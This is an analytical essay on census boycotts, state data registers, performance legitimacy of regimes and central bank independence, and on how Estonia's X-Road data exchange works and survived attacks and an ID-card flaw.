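West Germany's parliament approved a census in March 1982 with hardly any dispute. That September, the pacifist group War Resisters' International made the first call for a boycott. It argued that a government that would not say where its nuclear missiles were had no right to question its citizens. Few people responded at first, but by early 1983 the boycott had spread across the country.

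The law gave protesters a specific reason for suspicion because it let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers. Police and intelligence agencies had wanted a computerised national population system since the 1970s, and officials were already checking the political loyalty of applicants for government jobs. Frohman argues that computers and databases influenced the protesters more directly than memories of Nazi rule. The Dutch protests had combined both fears, so they don't show which mattered more. Americans, however, had objected to a government data centre in the 1960s without any experience of occupation or dictatorship.

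A survey for the interior ministry in autumn 1983 found that half the population opposed the census because they feared misuse of their data. Opposition was 92% among supporters of the Greens, a new party close to the protest movements, and 40% among supporters of the governing conservatives. Many of these more conventional opponents preferred a lawsuit to a boycott. The Constitutional Court suspended the census on 13 April 1983 (Deutschlandmuseum, *Stop the census!*), two weeks before it was due to start.

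### What the Constitutional Court decided

The final ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), recognised informational self-determination as part of the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. The Court reasoned that people who don't know what the authorities have recorded about them may avoid behaviour that stands out, such as attending a demonstration. It also held that computers had made the usual distinction between sensitive and harmless facts unreliable, because an address or job title that reveals little alone may reveal much more when combined with other files. The sensitivity of data therefore depended on how officials could use and link it.

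Popular accounts sometimes say that the Court struck down the whole census law, but it upheld most of it.

| Part of the 1983 law | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about people, homes and workplaces | Upheld, with extra safeguards | The state needed the figures for planning, and the answers alone could not produce personality profiles |
| Using answers to correct local population registers | Void | Registration offices could pass the data on for purposes nobody could foresee |
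| Giving ministries and other bodies individual records without names | Void | The law did not make the purpose clear, and the people were easy to identify |
| Giving municipalities similar records for local planning | Void | The purpose was again unclear |
| Giving researchers records without names or addresses | Upheld | Researchers seldom need to know who a person is |

The state may restrict this right for an overriding public interest, but only through a clear law that goes no further than necessary. When an office collects personal data for administration, such as taxes or benefits, the law must state the purpose precisely. The office may collect only what it needs for that purpose and may not stockpile identifiable data for unspecified future uses. The Court also required bans on using the data for other purposes, duties to inform people and delete records, and independent data protection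 officers.

Statistics needed different rules because nobody can list every future use of a census in advance. The Court let statisticians keep data for many purposes, but they had to treat answers as confidential, store names separately and delete the names as soon as possible. Parliament also had to ensure that people were told their rights in writing and that census takers did not work in their own immediate neighborhoods.

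The Court thought this protection would make the figures more accurate, because people who distrust the state may lie to it. That is reasonable, but confidentiality can also make errors harder to find. The statistical office complained in 1992 that the rules on separating and destroying forms had raised costs and prevented some later checks.

### The census of 1987

Parliament passed a new census law in November 1985. *Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, an official brochure, promised that the law scrupulously followed the Court's requirements. Towns had to separate their census offices from the rest of their administration. Those offices could use the population registers to find people but could no longer use people's answers to correct the registers. The government still insisted on counting everyone, and the Greens called for another boycott.

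In a trial census in Stuttgart in 1986, about 40% of people refused to cooperate fully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can't Count on Citizenry at Census Time*. West Berlin had found only 5,000 of the 20,000 census takers it needed, and Hamburg 3,000 of 13,000. The trial did not show that 40% would boycott the real census, though, because failing to cooperate "fully" could mean skipping a question as well as returning nothing.

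The census went ahead on 25 May 1987. The federal government reported to parliament that more than 98% of people had taken part by early 1988 (Bundesregierung 1988). The share of forms still missing was far below 1% in Bavaria but about 9% in Hamburg. A campaigners' account, Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung 1987* (1988), stressed that over a million people had still not returned their forms. The two figures are compatible, because 2% of a population of 61 million is 1.2 million.

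The number of people who gave false answers is much less certain. Landesarchiv Baden-Württemberg's *Boykott der Volkszählung* (1987) records a meeting in August 1987 at which boycotters admitted that hardly any of the expected 10% to 15% of outright refusers remained, but claimed that 40% to 60% of the population had given incomplete or false answers. They may have misread figures for the larger towns of Baden-Württemberg. Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung und »innere Sicherheit«* (1988) reports that 50% to 70% of forms in those towns came by post, and that 40% to 60% of these had errors or gaps. Faulty posted forms therefore made up 20% to 42% of all forms there.

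Many of the faults were also innocent, such as leaving out a child's marital status. The government said it had found no sign of widespread deliberate false answers. But privacy rules prevented statisticians from checking individual answers in a second survey, which they had done after earlier censuses, so nobody could measure the deception properly.

### Who opposed it, and who gave in?

The government also paid for research on how people had responded. For *Attitude to the Census* (1987), Gräf, Kühnel and Scheuch interviewed 1,403 people in the weeks after census day. All of them had taken part in an earlier round of the study and agreed to another. People who dislike official questions probably dislike survey questions too, so the study may have missed some of the firmest refusers.

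Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung und die Probleme der Begleitforschung* (1988) published early results from a research project on the West German census. The article was written by opponents of the census, who thought the research was biased against them. Critics of the census tended to be younger, better educated and further to the left. About 84% of Green voters viewed it negatively, compared with 49% of Social Democrats and 22% of conservatives. But so did 37% of people who were satisfied with West German democracy, so opposition was not limited to people who rejected the political system.

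People who disliked the census often took part anyway, and the threat of penalties made people more willing to do so. But 56% of those who supported the census opposed fining boycotters.

Some opponents responded to the pressure by advising people to pretend to comply. Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief an alle diejenigen, die sich nicht ohne weiteres volkszählen ließen* (1987), an open letter from that November, advised boycotters to copy Schweik, a fictional soldier who survives by seeming to obey. If many people took this advice, coercion raised the response rate partly by replacing blank forms with false ones.

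### From distrust to organised refusal

The more people refuse, the harder it is to punish each of them. If a city can pursue 2,000 cases, 2,000 refusers can all expect a penalty, but 40,000 would each face a one-in-20 risk. People who would join a large boycott may comply if they expect to be alone, so organisers have to convince them that others will refuse too. A census makes this easier because everyone receives the same form at the same time. West German organisers could also draw on existing networks. Rattinger's *Bevölkerungseinstellungen zum Zensus 2011* lists the census with nuclear power and nuclear missiles among the causes around which new protest movements formed.

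British opponents of identity cards organised their refusal through a conditional pledge. In 2005 more than 10,000 people promised to refuse to register, and to give £10 to a legal defence fund, if 10,000 others did the same. The Identity Cards Act of 2006 created a national register that would hold fingerprints and a record of identity checks, which critics feared officials could use to trace people's movements. Estonia also logs access to personal records, but lets people see who has looked at their own. The pledge was never really tested, because only about 15,000 people had cards when a new government scrapped the scheme in 2010. Both parties in that government had promised to abolish the cards, and it later destroyed the register.

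In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced that people would need a new digital identity to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. The polling company More in Common found that support for digital identity fell from 53% in June to 31% just after the announcement. Compulsion may explain much of the fall, but Starmer was also unpopular, and the poll can't separate the two effects. In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement for workers to use the new identity.

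In 1965 a committee led by the economist Richard Ruggles proposed a National Data Center, where researchers could combine statistics from different US federal agencies. Supporters said that it would not keep files on individuals. But to match a person's tax and Social Security records, the centre needed some way to identify that person, and critics saw that this would also make it possible to compile a dossier. Congressional hearings in 1966 turned the plan into a national controversy, and the government never built the centre. Americans had no form to boycott in this dispute, but opponents didn't need mass refusal because Congress could withhold its approval.

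In a March 2021 referendum, 64.4% of Swiss voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued a state-recognised electronic identity. Within days, members of every parliamentary group submitted motions for one issued by the state. The new version was voluntary and free, and kept the data on the user's phone. Voters approved it in September 2025 by 50.4% to 49.6%. Support had risen by about 15 percentage points, which suggests the changes answered a real objection, though other things had also changed in those four years. Many opponents still feared that a voluntary identity would become hard to do without.

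These cases suggest that distrust is more likely to become organised refusal when the state demands something from everyone at once and offers no earlier chance to stop the demand. The West German lawsuit fits this only partly. It won over many moderate opponents of the first census, but the Greens and their allies boycotted the second one even after the Court had dealt with some of their main complaints. The government continued to dismiss their concerns, which probably helped sustain the boycott.

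### Do registers earn consent?

A government can avoid boycotts by compiling its census from records it already has. The Netherlands now does this, adding data from sample surveys. This is cheaper, and it may suit the many Dutch people who had simply found questionnaires tiresome. But in 1983 West Germany's Constitutional Court rejected the argument that linking existing records would be less intrusive than a full census. Officials would first need a way to match files about the same person, and the Court had warned that a universal personal identifier could make full personality profiles possible.

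For its 2011 census, Germany questioned only about 10% of households and took the remaining data from existing records, according to Humanistische Union's *Zensus 2011* (2011). Critics objected in the group's *Gemeinsame Erklärung zum Zensus 2011* that the authorities had been merging data on the whole population since 2008 without properly telling people. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint, and there was no repeat of the 1987 boycott.

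The lack of protest is weak evidence of consent, because most people had no form to refuse. The state still needed housing questionnaires from owners, but almost four million, more than 15% of the total, were missing five months after census day, according to *Was sind das für Menschen?* (Marcks, 2011). Some owners may have been protesting, but others had probably forgotten or never received the form.

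Registers can also be wrong when nobody refuses to give data. Germany's 2011 census found about 1.5 million fewer residents than official estimates, partly because people who move abroad often don't tell the registration office.

It is easier to tell whether people consent when they know how the state links their records and can object. In a country that relies on registers, they may have to go to court to object, as Dutch campaigners did in the case that ended SyRI, a system that linked government records to look for welfare fraud.

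## How long can a government rely on results for its legitimacy?

People who never agreed to a government's methods may still accept them if their lives improve. A government can rely on such results for decades, as Suharto's did in Indonesia, but a single deep crisis may bring it down if people have no other reason to support it and no peaceful way to replace it. Experts have often lasted better inside democracies, where they do a limited job and elected politicians can change their instructions.

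### Why success can be dangerous too

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset separated legitimacy from effectiveness in his 1959 article *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*. He defined legitimacy as the degree to which people value institutions for their own sake and consider them right. In the late 1920s the German and Austrian republics were reasonably effective, but large and powerful groups rejected them. When the Depression made them ineffective as well, both democracies collapsed. Countries whose citizens accepted their institutions stayed democratic.

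This explanation can easily become circular, because an analyst may infer from a collapse that legitimacy must have been low. Lipset came close to this when he treated French support for a pro-German government after the defeat of 1940 as conclusive proof of low legitimacy. He also thought that several generations of effective government could create legitimacy. If so, a regime might eventually stop depending on results.

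The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems and is much the same as performance legitimacy. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how openly and accountably officials work. An elected minister who awards contracts in secret, for example, has input legitimacy but falls short on throughput. Procedural legitimacy covers both input and throughput.

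Huntington (1991) argued in *Democracy's Third Wave* that authoritarian governments had come to depend on performance because people in most countries now accepted democratic values. Voters can't replace a dictatorship's leaders, so its failures discredit the whole regime. But growth also causes trouble for a dictatorship by enlarging an educated urban middle class that wants a say in politics. In China, rapid growth in the 1980s led to demands for reform, which the leadership crushed in June 1989.

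Political scientist Andrew Nathan sees a similar long-term problem in surveys from 14 Asian countries between 2001 and 2016. As Democracy Digest (2020) reports, he argues that governments seeking good results promote modernisation, which conflicts with the traditional values that also support authoritarian rule.

### What happens when incomes fall?

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) classified the governments of 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from about 1950 to 1990, and checked whether a regime was more likely to fall the year after incomes had failed to grow. Dictatorships gave way to democracy in 2.6% of the years that followed a year without income growth and 1.8% of those that followed a year with it. Democracies became dictatorships in 5.2% and 1.6% of such years, respectively. Crises therefore seem to have been more dangerous for democracies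 than for dictatorships, which is the opposite of what Huntington's argument implies.

But that comparison mixes rich and poor countries. Splitting Przeworski and Limongi's counts at an income of $2,000 per person, in 1985 prices, changes the result.

| Regime | Fell after a year without growth | Fell after a year of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships, up to $2,000 | 1.8% (11 of 612) | 1.3% (13 of 1,030) |
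| Dictatorships, above $2,000 | 5.2% (10 of 191) | 2.7% (15 of 547) |
| Democracies, up to $2,000 | 11.2% (12 of 107) | 5.2% (11 of 210) |
| Democracies, above $2,000 | 2.7% (7 of 256) | 0.9% (9 of 1,038) |

Poor democracies were extremely fragile, but poor dictatorships survived most bad years, which suggests that those dictatorships had never depended much on results. Among countries with per capita incomes above $2,000, dictatorships were about twice as likely as democracies to fall after a bad year. No democracy with a per capita income above $6,055 fell.

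This supports Huntington only weakly, because just 25 of the richer dictatorships fell and chance could explain the gap between their good and bad years. The data may also understate the damage that crises do to dictatorships. Przeworski and Limongi treat successive dictatorships as one, so the Iranian revolution of 1979 doesn't count as a fall. Martinez found with satellite data that autocracies exaggerate growth most in years of weak growth, so some of their "good" years were probably bad.

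Relatively few dictatorships have had much economic success to rely on. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (Przeworski et al., 1996) counted 98 that began with incomes below $2,000, and only 26 of them had reached that level by the end of the study.

The evidence that economic success undermines dictatorships is mixed. Przeworski and Limongi found that dictatorships became more likely to fall as incomes rose to about $6,000, but less likely beyond that. They also warned against attributing every fall that follows growth to that growth. If Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2% risk of falling each year from causes unrelated to growth, it would have had about a 50% chance of falling between 1961 and 1995.

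Boix and Stokes objected in 2003 that a study starting in 1950 leaves out many countries that had already grown rich and become democratic. Using data from the mid-nineteenth century on, they found that development did make a transition to democracy more likely. Their objection is serious because the dictatorships that remained in 1950 may have been unusually good at surviving growth.

Researchers have recently paid more attention to the kind of dictatorship and the kind of crisis. Imam and Temple (2024) studied 123 developing countries from 1971 to 2016 and found that collapses in output were more likely to deepen under autocracy. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, found that slower growth in autocracies than in democracies is concentrated in regimes that give power to one person or a small elite. Pavlova, in the dissertation *Authoritarian Regimes and Financial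 Crises*, concludes that a regime's institutions can protect it during a financial crisis or encourage its elite to desert it.

### Indonesia's economists and Suharto's fall

General Suharto took power in Indonesia in 1966, after the army and its allies had killed at least 500,000 suspected communists. Inflation exceeded 600% that year. Suharto gave control of economic policy to a group of economists led by Widjojo Nitisastro. Critics called them the "Berkeley Mafia" because several had studied at the University of California, Berkeley. They balanced the budget with the help of foreign aid and welcomed foreign investors. Inflation fell to roughly 10% within a few years, and the economry grew by about 7% a year for three decades. The official poverty rate fell from 60% in 1970 to 11% in 1996.

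Suharto relied on more than growth. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) attributes the survival of autocracies to legitimation, repression and co-optation, which means giving potential rivals a stake in the regime. Suharto used all three. He jailed opponents, gave the army seats in parliament, and handed monopolies to relatives and business partners.

These favours limited what the economists could do. One of them, Mohammad Sadli, observed that bad times produced good policies and good times produced bad ones. When oil money was plentiful in the early 1970s, the state oil company ran up about $10 billion in debts. After oil prices fell in the 1980s, Suharto let the economists cut tariffs and open up banking, but they had much less success against his children's businesses.

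In July 1997 Thailand let its currency fall, and investors began to sell Indonesia's as well. The rupiah fell from about 2,400 to the dollar to more than 10,000 by late January 1998. A company that owed $1 million saw its debt grow from 2.4 billion rupiah to over 10 billion, while its Indonesian customers still paid in rupiah. The government closed 16 banks in November 1997 under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. Depositors didn't know which bank would close next, so they withdrew their money from others. One of the closed banks belonged partly to Suharto's son Bambang, who soon resumed business through another bank.

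In March 1998 Suharto formed a cabinet that included his eldest daughter and a timber tycoon who was one of his closest friends. The government raised fuel prices on 4 May. Eight days later security forces shot dead four students at a protest, and more than 1,000 people died in the riots that followed. Fourteen ministers then refused to join a new cabinet, and Suharto resigned on 21 May. The economy shrank by about 13% that year.

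In 1991, Huntington asked whether East Asia's dominant-party systems could survive a long slump, and placed Indonesia at the authoritarian end of the group. Indonesia's system did not survive. During the same crisis, South Koreans elected an opposition leader, Kim Dae-jung, in December 1997 and kept their constitution, while Malaysia's governing coalition stayed in power although the economy shrank by about 7%.

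The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky attributes the contrast with Malaysia to differences in each government's supporters. Malaysia restricted the movement of money abroad, which suited the Malay businesses and workers who backed the government. Suharto depended on both business owners who could move their money out of the country and others who couldn't, and no single policy suited both. Indonesia's slump was also almost twice as deep, so the comparison can't prove Pepinsky right, but it shows that economic failure alone doesn't determine whether a regime falls. Suharto was 76, had no agreed successor, and had left his allies few ways to save themselves except by abandoning him.

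### Why Brazil's generals left more slowly

Brazil's armed forces overthrew President João Goulart in 1964 and put economists in charge of policy. Roberto Campos and Octávio Gouvêa de Bulhões reduced inflation and set up a central bank. Under their successor, Antônio Delfim Netto, the economy grew by about 11% a year from 1968 to 1973, which were also the most repressive years of military rule.

Brazil's opposition won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake in 1974, when the economy was still growing. By then the new president, General Ernesto Geisel, had begun to relax military rule gradually. His government borrowed abroad to keep growth going, and the debt became much more expensive when interest rates rose around 1980. Incomes fell, and inflation passed 200% in 1983. The next year millions of people joined demonstrations for direct presidential elections. Congress rejected the proposal, but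 an electoral college chose a civilian, and military rule ended in March 1985.

Brazil can support either half of Huntington's argument, depending on when one thinks the dictatorship ended. Przeworski and Limongi date the transition to 1978, before the debt crisis, when incomes had roughly doubled since 1965, which suggests that success undermined the regime. Dating it to 1985 makes economic failure look more important. Most plausibly, the generals chose to start leaving during a period of growth, and the crisis then made it harder for them to control the pace of their exit.

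Brazil's generals could also leave power more easily than Suharto. Five of them served as president in turn, and Congress stayed open for most of the period, so power could change hands without the state breaking down. The army also kept some of its reputation. Huntington's *The Third Wave* reports that by 1989 Brazilians remembered Geisel's rule fondly. Annual inflation had been well below 100% under him and had since reached four digits.

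### How governments survive poor results

Spain's economy did much worse under its new democracy than in the last years of Francisco Franco's dictatorship. Unemployment rose from about 3% to 20%, and growth fell from about 7% a year to under 2%. According to Huntington, the share of Spaniards who thought democracy was the best system for their country fell from 77% in 1978 to 69% in 1980, but recovered to 85% by 1983, after voters had replaced the government. The weak economy drove a party from office but did little lasting damage to the democratic system. The high failure rate among poor democracies suggests that elections don't always protect the system this well.

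Some authoritarian governments with strong economic records have lasted for decades, including Singapore's since 1959 and China's since 1949, but neither relies on results alone. Von Soest and Grauvogel's *Identity, procedures and performance* draws on experts' assessments of how authoritarian regimes in 98 states justified their rule between 1991 and 2010. Regimes without real elections relied mostly on ideology, national history or the leader's personal qualities, while those that held elections put more weight on their procedures. Both kinds also claimed to provide welfare and security. This mixture makes it hard to tell how much support a government would lose if its economy failed.

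A government can also hide how badly it is doing. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern dictators survive by persuading people that they are competent, and use violence less openly than earlier dictators did. In their theory, ordinary people can't observe competence directly, so they judge it from living standards, official propaganda and what better-informed people tell them. A weak ruler therefore tries to censor or buy off the better informed.

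Suppose incomes fall in 20% of years under a competent ruler and 60% under an incompetent one, and people start out 70% sure that theirs is competent. If the news is accurate, one bad year cuts this confidence to 44%. But if an incompetent ruler can hide two-thirds of the bad years, people hear of a bad year 20% of the time under either kind of ruler. They learn nothing about their ruler from the news, so their confidence stays at 70%.

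A government can hide bad national statistics more easily than a rise in the price of rice, which is one reason a controlled press couldn't protect Suharto in 1998. Hiding the truth also becomes more expensive as more people get an education and can judge the economy for themselves, so growth may weaken this defence as well. In 1991, Huntington speculated about a technocratic "electronic dictatorship" that would rest on control of information, and persuasive AI systems could make one cheaper to run.

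### Experts inside a democracy

In November 2011 the interest rate on Italy's ten-year debt passed 7%, and Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi resigned. The president appointed Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, who formed a cabinet with no party politicians. The lower house of parliament approved it by 556 votes to 61. Monti's government raised the retirement age and reintroduced a property tax on main homes.

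Italy's borrowing costs fell during 2012, but much of the credit belongs to the European Central Bank, whose president promised that July to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. The Italian economy shrank by almost 3% that year. Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December, and Monti resigned. His alliance won about 10% of the vote in the next election, while the Five Star Movement, a new party that attacked the whole political class, won about 25%.

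Monti failed as a politician, but Italy's constitution survived. Parliament had approved his cabinet and could dismiss it, so the cabinet still had procedural legitimacy when its results disappointed people. But the main parties had all voted for its policies, which left angry voters with few established parties to turn to. Scharpf argued in 2012 that the euro crisis was destroying member states' ability to give European decisions democratic legitimacy. Italy fits this argument reasonably well, because its voters couldn't remove the European institutions that had pressed for many of the reforms.

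Central banks have a much narrower job than Monti had. The usual case for making them independent is that politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election. If workers and firms expect this, workers ask for higher wages and firms raise prices in advance, and the country gets more inflation without any lasting gain in jobs. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. This doesn't prove that independence lowered inflation, since countries that particularly dislike inflation may also be more willing to make their central banks independent.

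In Britain, politicians limit the central bank's mandate. Since 1997 the Treasury has set the inflation target and the Bank of England has chosen interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter. In an emergency the Treasury can temporarily take back control, but only with Parliament's approval. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022 against a target of 2%, yet the Bank kept its independence. People could judge it on one main figure, and politicians could have changed its instructions without changing the system of government.

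### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

The US Congress sets the aims of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, and can change them by law. The president appoints the Fed's seven governors to terms of up to 14 years but can remove them only for cause. In 2025 President Donald Trump demanded much lower interest rates. That August he tried to fire one of the governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. In January 2026 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had sent the bank subpoenas about his testimony on building renovations. Powell said the real issue was interest rates.

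On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, but made an exception for the Fed. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Fed governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while she fought her dismissal. *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the Court did not define how far the Fed's independence extends. *Federal Reserve independence secures an important, but not final, victory* (Tippett) and *SCOTUS' Narrow Protection of the Fed* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) both stress how narrow the ruling was.

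Supporters of presidential control reasonably argue that someone elected should answer for officials with this much power, especially after American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. But Congress can already change the Fed's instructions in public and after a debate, while a president who could fire governors over interest rates could change policy without a public debate. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021 and pressed for lower rates, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. The dismissals left the central bank with its legal mandate to control inflation but much less freedom to act on it. The United States is far from that position.

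## Why has Estonia's digital state lasted?

Eight prime ministers governed Estonia between 2001 and mid-2026, and all of them kept X-Road, the network through which the country's public bodies exchange data. X-Road does a job that every government needs done, and it leaves agencies in control of their own records and software, whereas OGAS and the NHS programme tried to impose systems from the centre. These features probably explain more of its survival than Estonia's small size or its lack of old computers, although both made it easier to start. X-Road has been much less successful at stopping officials from looking at data they shouldn't see.

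### One query between two agencies

Suppose a parent applies for a benefit, and an official at the Social Insurance Board needs to check in the population register whether the child lives at the same address. The official logs in to the board's own system with an identity card, and that system determines whether the official may make this kind of request. Under the X-Road (2023) architecture specification, the network checks only organisations, so the board has to check its own staff and send the official's identity with the request.

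The request goes first to the board's security server, the computer that connects the board to the network. As X-Road's *Data exchange* describes, this server signs the request, logs it and sends it directly to the register's security server. The signature is a number that the server calculates from the message and a secret key, so it no longer matches if anyone alters the message. The two servers also exchange certificates from an approved authority and encrypt their connection.

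The register's server then checks the signature, the certificate and whether the register has allowed the board to use this service. If these checks pass, it logs the request and passes it on. The reply returns the same way, signed by the register, and the board's server checks and logs it. If any check fails, the exchange stops.

An outside authority later certifies when the logged messages existed. According to the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions' *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*, each server normally requests one time stamp a minute to cover all its new messages. If the time-stamping service fails, servers keep working for up to four hours by default. Both sides keep signed logs, so it is hard for the board to deny making a request or for the register to deny what it answered.

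This exchange uses no central database. A central server keeps the list of members and approved certificate authorities, but the data never pass through it, and the European Commission notes that the centre has only statistics about the traffic. The network can run for hours or even days without that server. The board may still copy the child's address into its own file, so the design limits the spread of personal data but does not prevent it.

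A common gateway also saves a lot of work. The 954 databases form about 455,000 possible pairs (954 × 953 ÷ 2). Most pairs never need to exchange anything, but without a shared method, each pair that did would have to build its own secure connection. With X-Road, each database connects once. Its owners still have to agree with other agencies on what to share and what their terms mean, because X-Road doesn't translate between their definitions.

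None of these checks can establish whether the official had a good reason to ask. That depends on the rules around the network.

### The card, the law and the access log

Estonia introduced a compulsory identity card in 2002. Its chip holds one secret key for logging in and another for signing documents, each with its own PIN. A digital signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one, so people can complete most business with the state from home. In 2017, marriages, divorces and property sales were still exceptions, but The Irish Times' *‘Will you e-marry me?’* (2026) reports that Estonians can now apply to marry online.

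The Public Information Act forbids public bodies from setting up separate databases to collect the same data. This is the basis of the "once only" rule, under which people should have to give the state a fact only once. An agency that needs an address is supposed to get it from the population register. The rule saves people time and gives agencies a strong reason to join X-Road, since they need one another's records to do their work.

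Parliament must establish each register by law, and the government must then adopt detailed rules for it, before anyone may use it, according to the Chancellor of Justice (2026), an independent official who checks whether laws and agencies respect the constitution. Germany's Constitutional Court similarly required a clear law and a stated purpose in 1983.

People can also use an online log, the data tracker, to see which agencies have looked at their records. It covers only the databases that have joined it, and the authorities can hide some queries, such as those in a criminal investigation. Its deterrent effect depends on how many people check. If each person has a 2% chance of noticing an improper query, an official who looks up one neighbour will probably go unnoticed, but one who looks up 50 people has a 64% chance of being noticed by at least one of them.

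### How much do people use it?

Sirp's *Eesti digitiigri areng 2003–2025* (2026), an article by the political scientist Kristjan Vassil, uses X-Road's traffic to divide its history into phases.

| Period | Queries a year | Queries per service | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | About 100 million | About 100,000 | Connecting the main registers |
| 2010–2017 | Rising to about 500 million | Rising to about 300,000 | Heavier use of existing services |
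| 2025 | 3.7 billion | About 1 million | Automated exchange between systems |

In the early years, connecting one important register made dozens of new services possible, but since 2020 each new database has led to only about one new service. Vassil sees this as a sign of maturity, which seems right because the registers everyone needed were connected first.

The traffic is a much weaker measure of how useful the system is. Vassil estimates that the system saved about 3,200 years of people's time in 2025, assuming that citizens started 3% of the queries and that each of these saved 15 minutes. He calls this a thought experiment and thinks the figure is probably too low, but it could easily be too high. Three percent of 3.7 billion queries is 111 million, or about 85 per resident, and residents would not otherwise have made 85 trips each to a government office in a year. One online application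 can trigger several queries, and people check things more often when checking is easy.

Good access to services also doesn't guarantee that the services are good. *Estonia's radical transformation* (Kattel and Raudla, 2022) reports that Estonians' satisfaction with health care and education stayed below the average for rich countries throughout the 2010s. During the pandemic, few people used the contact-tracing app, and poor digital service hampered the vaccination programme.

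### The attacks of 2007 and the faulty cards of 2017

In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. Riots followed, and then about three weeks of cyberattacks. The attackers mostly flooded the websites of government bodies, banks and newspapers with traffic until the sites stopped responding. The largest bank had to suspend its online service briefly, and network operators blocked much of the traffic from abroad.

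Estonia came through the attacks well, but they were a fairly mild test of X-Road. The attackers were trying to make websites unavailable, which is much easier than breaking into an encrypted exchange. X-Road did lack an obvious target, because it has no central hub. The attacks also made security a national priority, and NATO opened a cyber defence centre in Tallinn in 2008.

The identity card flaw of 2017 was potentially much worse. The card's security relied on a public number that is the product of two very large primes. Anyone who finds the two primes can calculate the card's secret key, but finding them is normally impossible in practice. The card's chips, made by the German company Infineon, generated primes that followed a pattern, which left far fewer to search. The researchers who discovered the flaw estimated that cracking a key of the length Estonia used would take at most about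 100 years of processor time, but an attacker could finish much sooner by renting many processors at once.

The researchers reported the problem to RIA, Estonia's Information System Authority, on 30 August 2017. It affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The government announced the problem within a week but kept the cards working, and nearly a third of voters in October's local elections still voted online. On 3 November the government suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that about 327,000 people had updated their certificates by early December, from their own computers or at a police service point.

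Preparation and luck both helped. Estonia could update cards remotely and suspend certificates temporarily, while other countries had to cancel theirs. The chip happened to contain a second encryption method that the flaw didn't affect. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says the damage would have been much greater without this second method. People could also log in by phone with Mobile-ID, and its number of users rose by 26,000, to 160,000.

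RIA might have started sooner. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that Austria had already warned of the same problem, and that RIA examined the warning and judged it irrelevant to Estonia's cards.

By then Estonia could hardly have gone back to paper. Nearly 5,000 public and private services used the card, and RIA found that for most of them, meeting in person and signing by hand was no longer an acceptable alternative. This dependence made the flaw more dangerous, but it also gave politicians a reason to repair the system rather than abandon it.

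### Which explanations survive a comparison?

Estonia had few old systems to replace in the 1990s. When Finland offered a free analogue telephone exchange from the 1970s, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, later president, argued for refusing it and going digital. Ministries had so little money that they avoided large contracts and worked with small local firms and free software. Interviewed in *Estonia’s Digital Affairs Minister* (Ibrahim, 2026), the minister Liisa Pakosta contrasts Estonia with Switzerland, which never had a "burning need" to go digital.

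Others point to Estonia's size, its banks or the trust that came with independence. In a small country, the people who needed to cooperate often knew one another. Banks had taught many customers to do business online, and people could file taxes with their bank login before identity cards existed. Kattel and Raudla add that digital government became a symbol of leaving the Soviet past behind.

Comparing Estonia with Latvia and Lithuania helps test all of these explanations. The other two are also small, became independent at the same time, started with similar equipment and had some of the same banks. Yet Lithuania introduced identity cards with chips only in 2009, and Latvia in 2012. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, but the comparison suggests that favourable conditions were not enough. The trust explanation is also weak because a memory of occupation can just as easily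 make people suspicious of registers, as it did in the Netherlands in 1971.

Estonia differed more clearly in how the state and private firms worked together. For example, two banks and two telephone companies set up the company that issued the card's certificates. In a study that later became a 2019 book chapter, Rainer Kattel and Ines Mergel attribute Estonia's success to overlapping networks of officials, academics and business people. They also borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's "hiding hand", the idea that people sometimes take on a hard project because they underestimate its difficulty, and then find creative ways to finish it.

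The argument about networks is persuasive, but the hiding hand is hard to test, because people call naivety boldness only after a project has succeeded. British ministers also underestimated the difficulty of the NHS programme, which went badly. The important difference was probably the size of the projects. An Estonian agency that bought a poor system could replace it without delaying the others, while a late supplier in England delayed a whole region.

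Estonia combined informal cooperation with formal oversight. According to the Centre for Public Impact, every ministry needed approval for its computing plans from a state information systems department set up in 1993. This gave the central government some control over spending without making it responsible for running every system.

Political support also helped. Siim Sikkut, a former government chief information officer, said in Global Government Forum's *From mini-state to digital giant* that he had served seven ministers and three prime ministers, none of whom was afraid to fail. He added that not every leader had supported change, and that the specialists had made the most of their opportunities when they came. Most of those governments were coalitions with overlapping parties, so whether X-Road would survive a hostile government is untested.

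### Finland and other adopters

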